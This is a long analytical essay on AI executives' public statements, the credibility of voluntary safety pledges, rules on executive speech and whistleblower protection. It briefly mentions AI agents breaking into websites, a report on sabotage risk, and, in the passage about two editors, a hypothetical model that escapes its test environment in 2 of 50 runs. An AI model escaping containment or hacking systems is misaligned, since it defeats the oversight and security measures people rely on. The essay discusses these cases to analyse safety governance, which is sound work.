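Even if it were certain that opinion had changed, the cause would still be unknown. The warnings came in the same month as reports of AI agents breaking into websites, a rush of proposals in Congress and a White House accord on self-regulation. The warnings may have lowered opinion by three points while the accord raised it by nine. Or people may have been at their most alarmed during the September survey, and opinion then drifted back to normal. The effect of remarks is especially hard to isolate because executives tend to speak out when something has just gone wrong, and journalists then report the remark and the incident together.

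Researchers can measure a remark's effect better if they have a comparison group that it should affect less. In 2025, economists at Yale studied Elon Musk's effect on Tesla sales by comparing US counties with different politics. They estimated that Tesla lost at least a million US sales between October 2022 and April 2025 because his partisan activity turned away buyers in Democratic areas. This is good evidence that a chief executive's public conduct can drive away customers. However, the estimate covers his donations and government job as well as his posts, and few AI leaders are as famous or as partisan.

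### What experiments add

Experiments avoid the problem of timing because researchers randomly assign which statement each person sees. No known experiment has tested real remarks by the heads of AI companies this way, but several are similar.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three experiments in 2025 with a total of 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the popular complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. The finding probably applies to executives' warnings too, at least in the short run, though the researchers didn't test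 whether readers trusted the person giving the warning.

Hype can also backfire. In a 2024 study by Mesut Cicek and colleagues, people were less willing to buy a product when its description mentioned artificial intelligence, especially if the product seemed risky. However, a product description differs greatly from an interview, and many more people have used chatbots since then.

The best-known experiment on a named chief executive concerns Tim Cook of Apple. Aaron Chatterji, who later became OpenAI's chief economist, and Michael Toffel studied Cook's criticism of a 2015 Indiana law that opponents said would let businesses turn away gay customers. Hearing the concern about discrimination reduced support for the law, but it made little difference whether the concern was attributed to Cook, a mayor or nobody. Learning of Cook's stance also made people who agreed with him more inclined to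 buy Apple products. If AI is similar, a chief executive's warning may increase support for regulation mainly because of its argument, and the same warning from an unknown scientist could work about as well. But AI may differ, because its executives have a very large financial interest in AI rules, while Cook had no obvious one in Indiana's law.

Research on corrections fits Altman's two episodes fairly well. In a 2004 study by Peter Kim and colleagues, students watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing a false tax return. An apology repaired trust better when the accusation was of incompetence, and a denial worked better when it was of dishonesty. But a denial did badly if evidence of guilt followed. In 2024 Altman denied having known about the exit terms, and evidence to the contrary followed within days. His 2026 apology for being "sloppy" admitted to incompetence, which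 is easier to forgive, but many of his critics were accusing him of opportunism.

Promises can also help restore trust, if the speaker hasn't lied. In a 2006 experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues, players passed money to a partner who sometimes kept it all. Trust recovered when the partner then behaved well, and faster if he had promised to change. It never fully recovered if he had also deceived them. The players could see at once whether their partner had kept his word, but ChatGPT's users usually can't check an executive's promises that quickly.

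### Are warnings of catastrophe marketing?

Sceptics say AI leaders warn of catastrophe to make their products sound powerful. Others think the warnings make people trust the speaker less. Both can be true, because a warning reaches several audiences. A warning that leads an investor to think a company is building the most important technology in history may also lead a parent to think the company is building something dangerous and won't stop.

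The September warnings are hard to explain as marketing alone, because advertisers don't normally ask for outside oversight. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for government regulation and for outside evaluators to have "ongoing, employee-like access" to AI companies, with offices, badges and laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. A sceptic could still cite Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants rules to hold back smaller rivals, but that is an accusation of lobbying rather than marketing. Huamani also reports that some other tech leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own, which would be odd if everyone in the industry saw alarm as good for business.

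There is some evidence that executives' statements backfire, though it is mostly opinion. Mills reported that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing decisions to machines is feeding the backlash, and Altman evidently thought such talk made a bad sales pitch. Axios wrote that executives' own predictions of job losses are making Americans more apprehensive. That is plausible, but the poll figures it reported compare parties and generations, not people who had heard the predictions with people who hadn't.

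Anthropic's high ranking in May doesn't settle the matter either. It warns more than its rivals, but it had also just refused the Pentagon at great expense, and people may have admired the refusal. A 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues suggests why that could matter. In it, a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for tougher courts, because this was against his own interest. A warning from an AI executive may likewise persuade listeners if they think it goes against his interests, and fail if they think he is trying to sell something.

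The surveys suggest that public opinion changed little. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, after a summer of incidents and a month of alarming statements, 64 percent said in an AP-NORC poll that it was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The two polls worded the question differently, so they could hide a small change, but a large one is unlikely. Most people were already worried and distrusted the companies, so the warnings had less room to change opinion.

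A fairly cheap experiment could test whether executives' warnings work as marketing and whether they reduce trust in the speaker. Researchers would show people the same warning from a chief executive, a university scientist or an employee who had given up her shares, and tell half of them that the speaker also wanted binding regulation. If warnings work as marketing, the chief executive's version should make people think his product is more capable and want to use it. If warnings reduce trust, people who read his should rate him as less honest than do people who read an ordinary interview with him. The call for regulation should then restore some of that trust, unless people think he expects the rules to hurt his rivals more.

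## How much an informal safety promise is worth

An executive who promises to hold back a dangerous model benefits straight away, though other people may not find out for years whether he meant it. Recruits and customers may choose his company because of the promise, and legislators may decide that a new law can wait.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no penalty when it is false. Cheap talk can still be useful. A driver who signals left usually turns left, because he wants to avoid a crash too. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk carries less information as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge. Those interests can differ widely in AI safety, since a company that intends to release a model whatever the tests show still wants people to think it is careful.

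A costly signal is one that a sincere speaker can send more easily than an insincere one. The maker of a reliable car can offer a ten-year warranty cheaply, but the maker of a bad car would lose a lot of money on repairs, so even a buyer who knows nothing about engines can learn something about the car from its warranty. Spending money isn't enough on its own, since a company that pays for a safety advertisement shows only that it can afford one.

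A promise is therefore informative if an insincere speaker would expect to lose more by breaking it than he gains by making it. If he gains *G* from the promise, loses *L* if he is caught breaking it, and is caught with probability *p*, the condition is *pL* > *G*. The promise must also remain worth making for a sincere speaker, who may worry about being penalized for an honest mistake.

Dario Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down. He sees this as a way to make rivals behave better. It may well do that, but the prospect of attracting recruits also gives a careless company a reason to make promises it won't keep.

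Suppose there are 100 AI companies, and 50 of them would delay a model that failed its safety tests. An observer can't tell which 50, so she gives any one company a 50 percent chance of being careful. Promising to delay is easy, and 48 of the careful companies and 45 of the careless ones do it. Of the 93 companies that promise, 48 are careful, so hearing the promise raises her estimate only to about 52 percent.

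Now suppose that a company must pay a $400 million penalty for breaking the promise, and that a breach has a one in four chance of leading to payment. The promise is worth $50 million in recruits and goodwill. A careless company that planned to break it would expect to pay $100 million, so most careless companies stay silent, but five misjudge the risk and promise anyway. Ten careful companies also stay silent for fear of a mistake, and the other 40 promise. The observer now knows that 40 of the 45 companies making the promise, or 89 percent, are careful.

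If the chance of getting caught fell to one in ten, the expected loss would be $40 million, and careless companies would start making safety promises again. California's fine of up to $1 million for a false statement about catastrophic risk would be far too small to deter them in this example, even if the state caught every offender. A large penalty may also lead some careless companies to make promises and then keep them, which would protect the public just as well.

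### What could make a promise binding

Suppose a chief executive tells a podcast host, "If a model fails our safety tests, we won't release it." Listeners probably couldn't enforce that promise as a contract, because a contract normally requires each side to give something, and they have given nothing. A government customer could put the same promise in a purchase agreement and would then have a right to enforce it.

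Courts sometimes enforce a promise made without a bargain if the speaker should have expected someone to rely on it, someone reasonably did, and it would be unjust to let the speaker break it. The best claimant might be an engineer who turned down a better-paid job because an executive promised not to release a model that failed safety tests. She would still struggle, because the company chooses the tests and decides what counts as failing them. Her employment contract may also include a clause replacing any earlier assurances. If she won, she would probably get money for her lost salary, and the company could still release the model.

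Charity law constrains OpenAI more than most AI companies, because a nonprofit controls its business and state attorneys general can hold a charity to its purpose. But that purpose is set by legal documents, which a podcast remark doesn't amend. Musk's attempt to enforce OpenAI's founding mission failed because he sued too late.

OpenAI made more enforceable promises in October 2025, when it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general so that it could restructure. One was to appoint, within a year, a second director to the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the business's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), from an advocacy site, notes that OpenAI did this about six weeks before the deadline, making two such directors out of 11, and calls this the bare minimum. But OpenAI kept the promise, which was specific, had a deadline and gave a public official grounds to act if OpenAI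 broke it.

Consumer law does little to enforce an informal safety promise, because few customers choose a chatbot based on how its maker would treat a future model. A company that meant its promise when it made it and later changed its mind may also not have deceived anyone.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, so that framework can be binding. A podcast remark isn't part of the framework, and the company can change the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic's best-known promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that describes how it will manage catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that Anthropic meets its statutory obligations through a separate document.

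### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. This sounded like a serious commitment, because computing power is expensive and OpenAI's product teams wanted it too.

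In May 2024, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given its safety team the promised share. According to Quartz's summary, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI had disbanded the team the week before the report, after both team leaders resigned. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2%.

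It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the pledge because, according to one of the sources, the company never made clear whether it meant 20 percent a year for four years or 5 percent a year. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023. Under the 5 percent reading, it promised the team five units a year, or 20 in total. If its computing power then tripled, five units would be less than 2 percent of the new total, which is within the range the New Yorker reported.

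When senators asked about the pledge in 2024, OpenAI's answer fit the narrower reading. The company also described the pledge's purpose as AI safety, which is much broader than superalignment. The pledge's four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say it has time.

Few readers of the announcement, however, would have expected the share to be 2 percent or the team to be gone within a year. The refused requests, if the sources described them accurately, are also better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the percentage. A pledge of a stated number of chip-hours each quarter, checked by an outside accountant, would have been much harder to evade. The public learned of the problem only because people familiar with the team talked to a reporter.

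### Murati's testimony about a safety review

Companies also promise to review new models for safety before release, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a leader has tried to skip the review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described one such attempt in video testimony played at the *Musk v. OpenAI* trial in May 2026. She said Sam Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the company's internal safety review board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

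Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing," according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). She evidently didn't think Altman had misunderstood his lawyers, though he might have.

Altman testified the following week, and Musk's lawyers used statements by Murati and other former colleagues to attack his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Neither Altman nor OpenAI is known to have publicly answered Murati's account of the safety review. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported OpenAI's general reply to the lawsuit, that Musk wanted to undermine a competitor, which may be true but doesn't address her account.

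The jury never had to decide whether Murati was right. She now runs a rival AI company, which gives her some reason to criticise Altman, but she was testifying under oath, so her account deserves more weight than if she had given it on a podcast. If it is accurate, the review depended on a senior colleague checking what the chief executive had told her.

### How researchers have graded the White House and Seoul commitments

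In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including security testing and sharing information about risks. More companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public information to score the companies' conduct against a rubric. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent.

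A low score can mean that a company did little or that it disclosed little, and the researchers couldn't always tell which. They found that the commitments were often too vague to show what would count as meeting them. The White House had also set up no way to monitor the companies. In terms of the earlier example, *p* was close to zero for any breach a company kept to itself. Apple joined a year after the first group, which may explain part of its score.

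At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. They said the frameworks would define intolerable risks, and that they wouldn't develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. The newest broad grading of AI companies on safety is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, which includes the Seoul commitments as one of its 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grade for safety frameworks, which is the closest the index comes to a score on the Seoul commitments.

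| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Z.ai, a Chinese company, signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, but according to the index it still has no published framework. The company clearly broke a promise that had a deadline, and it appears to have faced very few consequences. Mistral, a French signatory, got an F for its framework, and the index recommends that it publish a full one.

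According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. A company can therefore publish a framework, as it promised in Seoul, and later remove the pledge to pause.

The institute isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its worries. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own controls. The experts also chose their own weights, so another panel might well give different grades. These problems matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can check it by comparing the old documents with the new ones.

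OpenAI could score 83 percent in the White House study and a C in the index because the study measured whether companies had done what they promised, while the index mostly measures whether their practices are good enough. A company can do well in the study by promising only what it already does.

In September 2026, the Trump administration got Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to sign a new joint commitment on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, fairly describes its legal force. The commitment may still be easier to check than the 2023 version, because the White House has told developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

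### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, linked each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models advance faster than its safeguards.

The pledge was always less firm than it sounded. As Williams and Freund explain, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency. The second, from October 2024, had a broader exception in a footnote, which let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was passing, or about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

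Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the federal government had done little about safety, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

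The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. If a rival without such measures is close behind, which is probably the most likely case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

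In return, Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of dated safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund, who had never expected Anthropic to pause, disliked the new version at first but came to think it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less forgiving, and wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises many people relied on when making important decisions.

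### Honest revision or retreat

The case for letting companies revise their safety promises is that they know more now than when they made them. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, though they can't show that it is high either. A longer laboratory trial may finish only after a more powerful model is out. A company that had promised to follow a particular test forever would have to keep using it even after it stopped being informative. A rigid promise can also make a company less honest, because a company that would have to stop if a model crossed a line has a reason not to admit that one has.

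The case against is that a safety promise matters most when it has become expensive to keep, which is also when the company most wants to change it. Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, which works only because he can't untie himself. If a company can rewrite its promise without penalty, a careless company loses nothing by making one, and the observer is back to 52 percent.

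The timing of a revision is good evidence of whether it is a retreat. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to document its case that it had dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement, which looks like a retreat. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although its policy didn't yet require one.

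A company's reasons for changing a promise also matter. If new research shows that a danger is smaller than people feared, relaxing a safeguard against it is an honest revision. Anthropic's point about unreliable tests is partly of this kind, though poor tests could equally justify more caution. Its argument about competitors is different, because Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and people wanted a pause pledge mainly for the case where competitors kept going. Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would make the world less safe, but that is a reason not to have made the pledge at all.

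A company that revises a promise honestly should also keep the old version where people can find it. Anthropic does this well. It publishes each version of its policy with a log of changes, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording and target date of goals it has finished or changed. In February, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported success on 6 October. It judged its own success, but readers can at least see the original goal.

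The company has also been open about small failures. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, which nobody outside would have noticed. It then extended the permitted interval from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed work. The explanation is plausible, but if a company relaxes each rule it misses, it can eventually comply with all of them without having become more careful.

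Version 3.0 was therefore an honest revision in its reporting but a retreat on the pause, which Anthropic explained openly. The arrangement's greatest weakness is that no outsider can refuse changes. Anthropic's board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up to protect its mission. A company could make its promises more believable by agreeing that any weakening would apply only to models it starts training at least six months after the change. This would stop it from weakening a rule just because a nearly finished model was about to break it.

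On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than a promise, because it gives competitors six weeks to gain ground and the company had no obligation to wait. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. If investors were rewarding the delay, a less careful company might copy it for the same reward, though one morning's trading can't show why a price moved.

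Amodei wrote in the same essay that if Anthropic ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". He gave no test or date for this, and only he and his colleagues can know what they believe. His promise about the delay is slightly firmer. He said Anthropic might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic could make this promise much more informative by publishing now which results would satisfy it, and by letting the outside evaluators already working inside the company announce whether it had reached them.

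## Rules companies set for what their leaders say

A company can set rules for how its leaders speak so that outsiders will believe them. *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (Barbero, Conley and colleagues, 2024), a US government filing in the Supreme Court, cites a survey in which 77 percent of firms had a social media policy. But no leading AI company is known to have published the rules that apply to its chief executive's posts and interviews. The best evidence of how such rules work comes from Netflix and Tesla.

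### A Facebook post about Netflix

On 3 July 2012 Reed Hastings, Netflix's chief executive, used his personal Facebook page to congratulate a colleague because customers had watched more than a billion hours of video in June. Netflix had last reported two billion hours for a quarter, or about 667 million a month, so the new figure was nearly 50 percent higher. Hastings hadn't consulted the company's lawyers, finance chief or investor relations staff. Netflix's shares, which were already rising that morning, went from $70.45 when he posted to $81.72 at the end of the next trading day.

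Regulation FD forbids listed US companies from giving important unpublished information to some investors before others. The SEC investigated Hastings's post but took no action. The SEC (2013) explained in its report on the case that companies may use social media for investor news if they tell investors beforehand which accounts to watch. Without that notice, a post on an executive's personal page probably breaks the rule, even if the executive has a large following, as Hastings did with more than 200,000 subscribers.

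Now that Anthropic is listed, the same rule applies to Dario Amodei. If he disclosed an important delay only on his personal website, the SEC might object unless Anthropic had told investors to look there.

A company can easily tell investors where its leaders will post news, but this affects only who hears a remark and when, not whether it is true. In 2013, Tesla told investors to follow Elon Musk's Twitter account for company news. After his "funding secured" tweet, the SEC (2018) complained that Tesla had no procedure for checking that his tweets were accurate or complete.

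### Musk's settlement with the SEC

Musk and Tesla settled with the SEC in September 2018 without admitting or denying its allegations. Each paid $20 million, and Musk stepped down as Tesla's chairman for at least three years. He also had to get Tesla's approval before publishing anything in writing that could reasonably contain information important to shareholders. Tesla had to oversee his other statements about the company, but he didn't need advance approval for interviews or podcasts.

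On 19 February 2019 Musk tweeted, without approval, that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. Hours later he posted an approved correction, explaining that he meant Tesla would be making cars at a rate of about 500,000 a year by December, and that he expected it to deliver about 400,000 in 2019. Tesla delivered about 367,500, so legal review made his statement much more accurate, but the wrong number had already been visible to his 24 million followers for hours.

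The SEC asked a judge to hold Musk in contempt. It told her it was "stunning" that he hadn't sought approval for a single tweet about Tesla, according to *Elon Musk Hasn’t Had a Single Tesla Tweet Pre-Approved by a Lawyer* (Hull, 2019). The correction seems to have been an exception. Musk argued that the first tweet was celebratory and not important enough to need approval. Judge Lewis Liman, who took over the case, later wrote that this argument "bordered on the risible". His opinion is attached to *Notice of Appeal* (Spiro, 2022), which Musk's lawyer filed to challenge it.

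The original rule left Musk to judge which of his tweets were important. In April 2019, Musk and the SEC replaced that test with a list of topics that always need a lawyer's approval, including Tesla's finances, production numbers and possible mergers (Los Angeles Times, *Elon Musk, SEC settle legal fight over his tweets about Tesla*, 2019). It is much easier to check whether a tweet mentions production than whether investors would care about it.

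Musk and Tesla still disputed which of his tweets needed approval. Tesla said his tweet about how many solar roofs it would produce didn't need approval because it was aspirational. When he wrote "Tesla's stock price is too high imo", the company said he was giving a personal opinion, as CFO Dive reported. The SEC rejected both arguments. In a May 2020 letter, it accused Tesla of not enforcing its own rules "despite repeated violations by Mr. Musk", according to Fox Business' *Tesla failed to oversee Elon Musk's tweets, SEC argued in letters*.

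In November 2021 Musk asked his followers whether he should sell a tenth of his Tesla shares, and more than seven million people voted. He hadn't sought approval for the post, although his own share sales were on the list of topics that required it. The SEC demanded documents, and Musk asked the courts to end the arrangement. An appeals court refused in May 2023, noting that the SEC had opened "just three inquiries" into his tweets since 2018 and that each tweet had plausibly broken the settlement, as Fortune (2023) reported. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2024.

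It is hard to call the settlement a success. Tesla's lawyers had to police Musk, who ran their company, and no court is known to have fined him for an unapproved tweet. Three inquiries in more than four years could mean that he mostly complied after 2019, or that the SEC lost interest in smaller breaches. He may also have dropped some posts that would have needed approval, but nobody can count those. Barbero and colleagues told the Supreme Court that the SEC hadn't put a similar term in any other settlement, so there are no comparable cases.

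The 2019 correction suggests that review can work if the executive submits to it. To encourage this, an AI company could have the reviewing lawyer report to independent directors, who can discipline the chief executive. Tesla had a committee of independent directors to oversee Elon Musk's communications, but that evidently wasn't enough to make him submit to review.

### Spokespeople, labels, corrections and logs

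Many companies let only approved people speak for them. This may stop a junior engineer from giving a reporter unpublished revenue figures, but it does little to prevent the remarks that cause the most trouble, because any list of approved speakers would include the chief executive. Sarah Friar was OpenAI's finance chief when she suggested a government "backstop" at a conference, so she would have been on the list too.

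Companies can also ask people to label their views as personal. A label helps readers see that the company hasn't endorsed a post, but it gives the company little legal protection. The SEC wasn't persuaded by Musk's "imo" ("in my opinion"), and even if an employee labels a remark about their work as personal, an opponent in court could still use it as evidence against the company.

Executives often correct themselves in public after a bad reaction, as Friar did on LinkedIn. But they decide for themselves what needs correcting, and they are more likely to notice a remark that angered people than one that made the product seem safer than it is. A company could give that decision to someone else, such as the head of the team whose test results the executive described.

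A log of commitments helps people remember what a company promised. Anthropic publishes a log matching its practices to its formal pledges, such as those it made in Seoul. But Anthropic writes the log itself, and it has no obvious place for a promise Amodei makes on a podcast.

### Employees who warn the public

These controls are weakest against someone who is leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning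 about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

Two senior colleagues who were staying backed him in public. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI systems, said he was posting in a personal capacity and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He also said the risk from current models was low, but most headlines left that out, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

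Coxon's posts had by far the largest audience, but a lawyer suing Anthropic might find Hubinger's and Marks's more useful. If Coxon had already left the company when he posted, the hearsay rule would make his posts harder to use against it. Hubinger and Marks still worked there and were writing about their own field, so a judge would probably admit their posts despite Marks's label.

Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares, a time when companies usually keep their staff quiet. It made no public response, and there is no sign that it punished either man. It may have wanted its researchers to speak freely, or it may have feared losing them. Semafor joked in a mock prospectus that if an AI company stopped its employees from scaring people, there was "no guarantee they will remain". That risk is probably real, because AI researchers can easily find other jobs.

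If Anthropic had fired them, the law might not have helped much. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. A post on X is also not one of the kinds of report that California's SB 53 protects. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* lists those as reports made within the company, to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities.

SB 53 could still make a chief executive more careful in interviews. It forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law's whistleblower protections cover reports of violations of any of its binding rules. An engineer who hears her chief executive misdescribe the company's test results on a podcast can therefore report him to the attorney general under those protections.

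An employee has less protection if she thinks a model is dangerous but nobody has broken the law. SB 53 then protects only employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents, and the danger must meet the law's narrow definition of a catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press published an argument that this is too much for a worried employee to prove. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, according to a California Assembly bill analysis, although Transformer wrote that a good lawyer could argue that some are still covered.

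Federal law adds some protection for employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. But in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the act doesn't protect those who go to the press.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) draws a similar line. The company promises not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith, and lets them contact outside authorities without telling it first, but it treats leaks to the media as misconduct. An appendix for the EU notes that the law there sometimes protects public disclosure, for example when an employee reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public, or when earlier reports led to no action. An OpenAI engineer in Dublin may therefore have more protection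 for talking to a newspaper than one in San Francisco.

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. AIWI had advised OpenAI on the revision, so it was partly praising changes it had asked for. Other companies have disclosed less. In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but hadn't published them, and Z.ai preferred not to answer.

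### One warning, two editors

Liability can make leaders check their facts or stop talking about risks. Research on company forecasts suggests that it does lead companies to say less. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies tended to tell investors less after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) found that high-technology companies published more forecasts after Congress gave forecasts extra legal protection in 1995. But these studies are about sales and profits, and a chief executive may treat a warning about catastrophe differently.

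Suppose the head of an AI company drafts this post: "Our new model is scary good at hacking. It broke out of its test environment, and it could take down a hospital. But we'll have it locked down before launch."

A cautious lawyer would object to every sentence in the post. If the model later harmed a hospital, the post would show that the company had foreseen the harm. The promise about the launch might also turn out to be false. She might rewrite the post as "Advanced AI models may present cybersecurity risks. We continue to invest in safeguards."

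A safety researcher would also cut "scary good", because it is vague, and the claim about the hospital, because nobody has tested it. But he would add what his team saw: "In October the model escaped its test environment in 2 of 50 runs. We closed the route it used, and it hasn't escaped in 200 runs since. I think there's about a one in ten chance that it finds another way out this year." He might point out that 200 clean runs can't rule out an escape rate as high as 1.5 percent. If the company does 10,000 runs a month, that rate would mean 150 escapes a month.

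The lawyer's version could be misleading because it states that models "may" present risks when the model has already escaped. Alphabet made the same mistake with Google+. The researcher's version would help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about the fault, but it would also help the company show that it had acted. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should cover the researcher's version if the test records support it.

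The researcher still needs the lawyer to check his numbers against the records, remove anything that would help an attacker, and make clear that "one in ten" is his own estimate. She should also ask what the chief executive meant by "locked down". If the chief executive is willing to be held to a promise, he could write, "We won't release the model until an outside tester has run it 1,000 times without an escape." If he isn't, he should leave the promise out.

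Anthropic's share prospectus was a test of this kind. It named existential risks to humanity, but didn't repeat Hubinger's estimate or his view that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. State of AI had written in September that "the candor that has been free is about to acquire a price", and had predicted that the company would present extinction as a regulatory and reputational problem. That prediction was too pessimistic.

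### Which proposals have evidence behind them

There is fairly good support for having leaders separate facts from forecasts. US courts treat the two differently, so a leader who marks the boundary is less likely to lose a lawsuit over an honest prediction. Putting numbers on forecasts also helps. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) found that people reading sentences from climate reports understood phrases such as "very likely" quite differently from what the scientists meant, and that adding a numerical range reduced the problem. An AI executive who says "about one in ten" is probably also easier to understand than one who says "could", although no known study has tested this with AI warnings.

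The case for giving each promise a date and a named owner is more mixed. Dates clearly make promises easier to check. The White House commitments were hard to grade because many were vague, whereas anyone could see whether OpenAI had appointed a second independent director on time. It is less clear that dates make companies keep their promises, since Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline. Naming an owner who must report publicly on whether the company kept its word seems sensible, but is supported only by argument.

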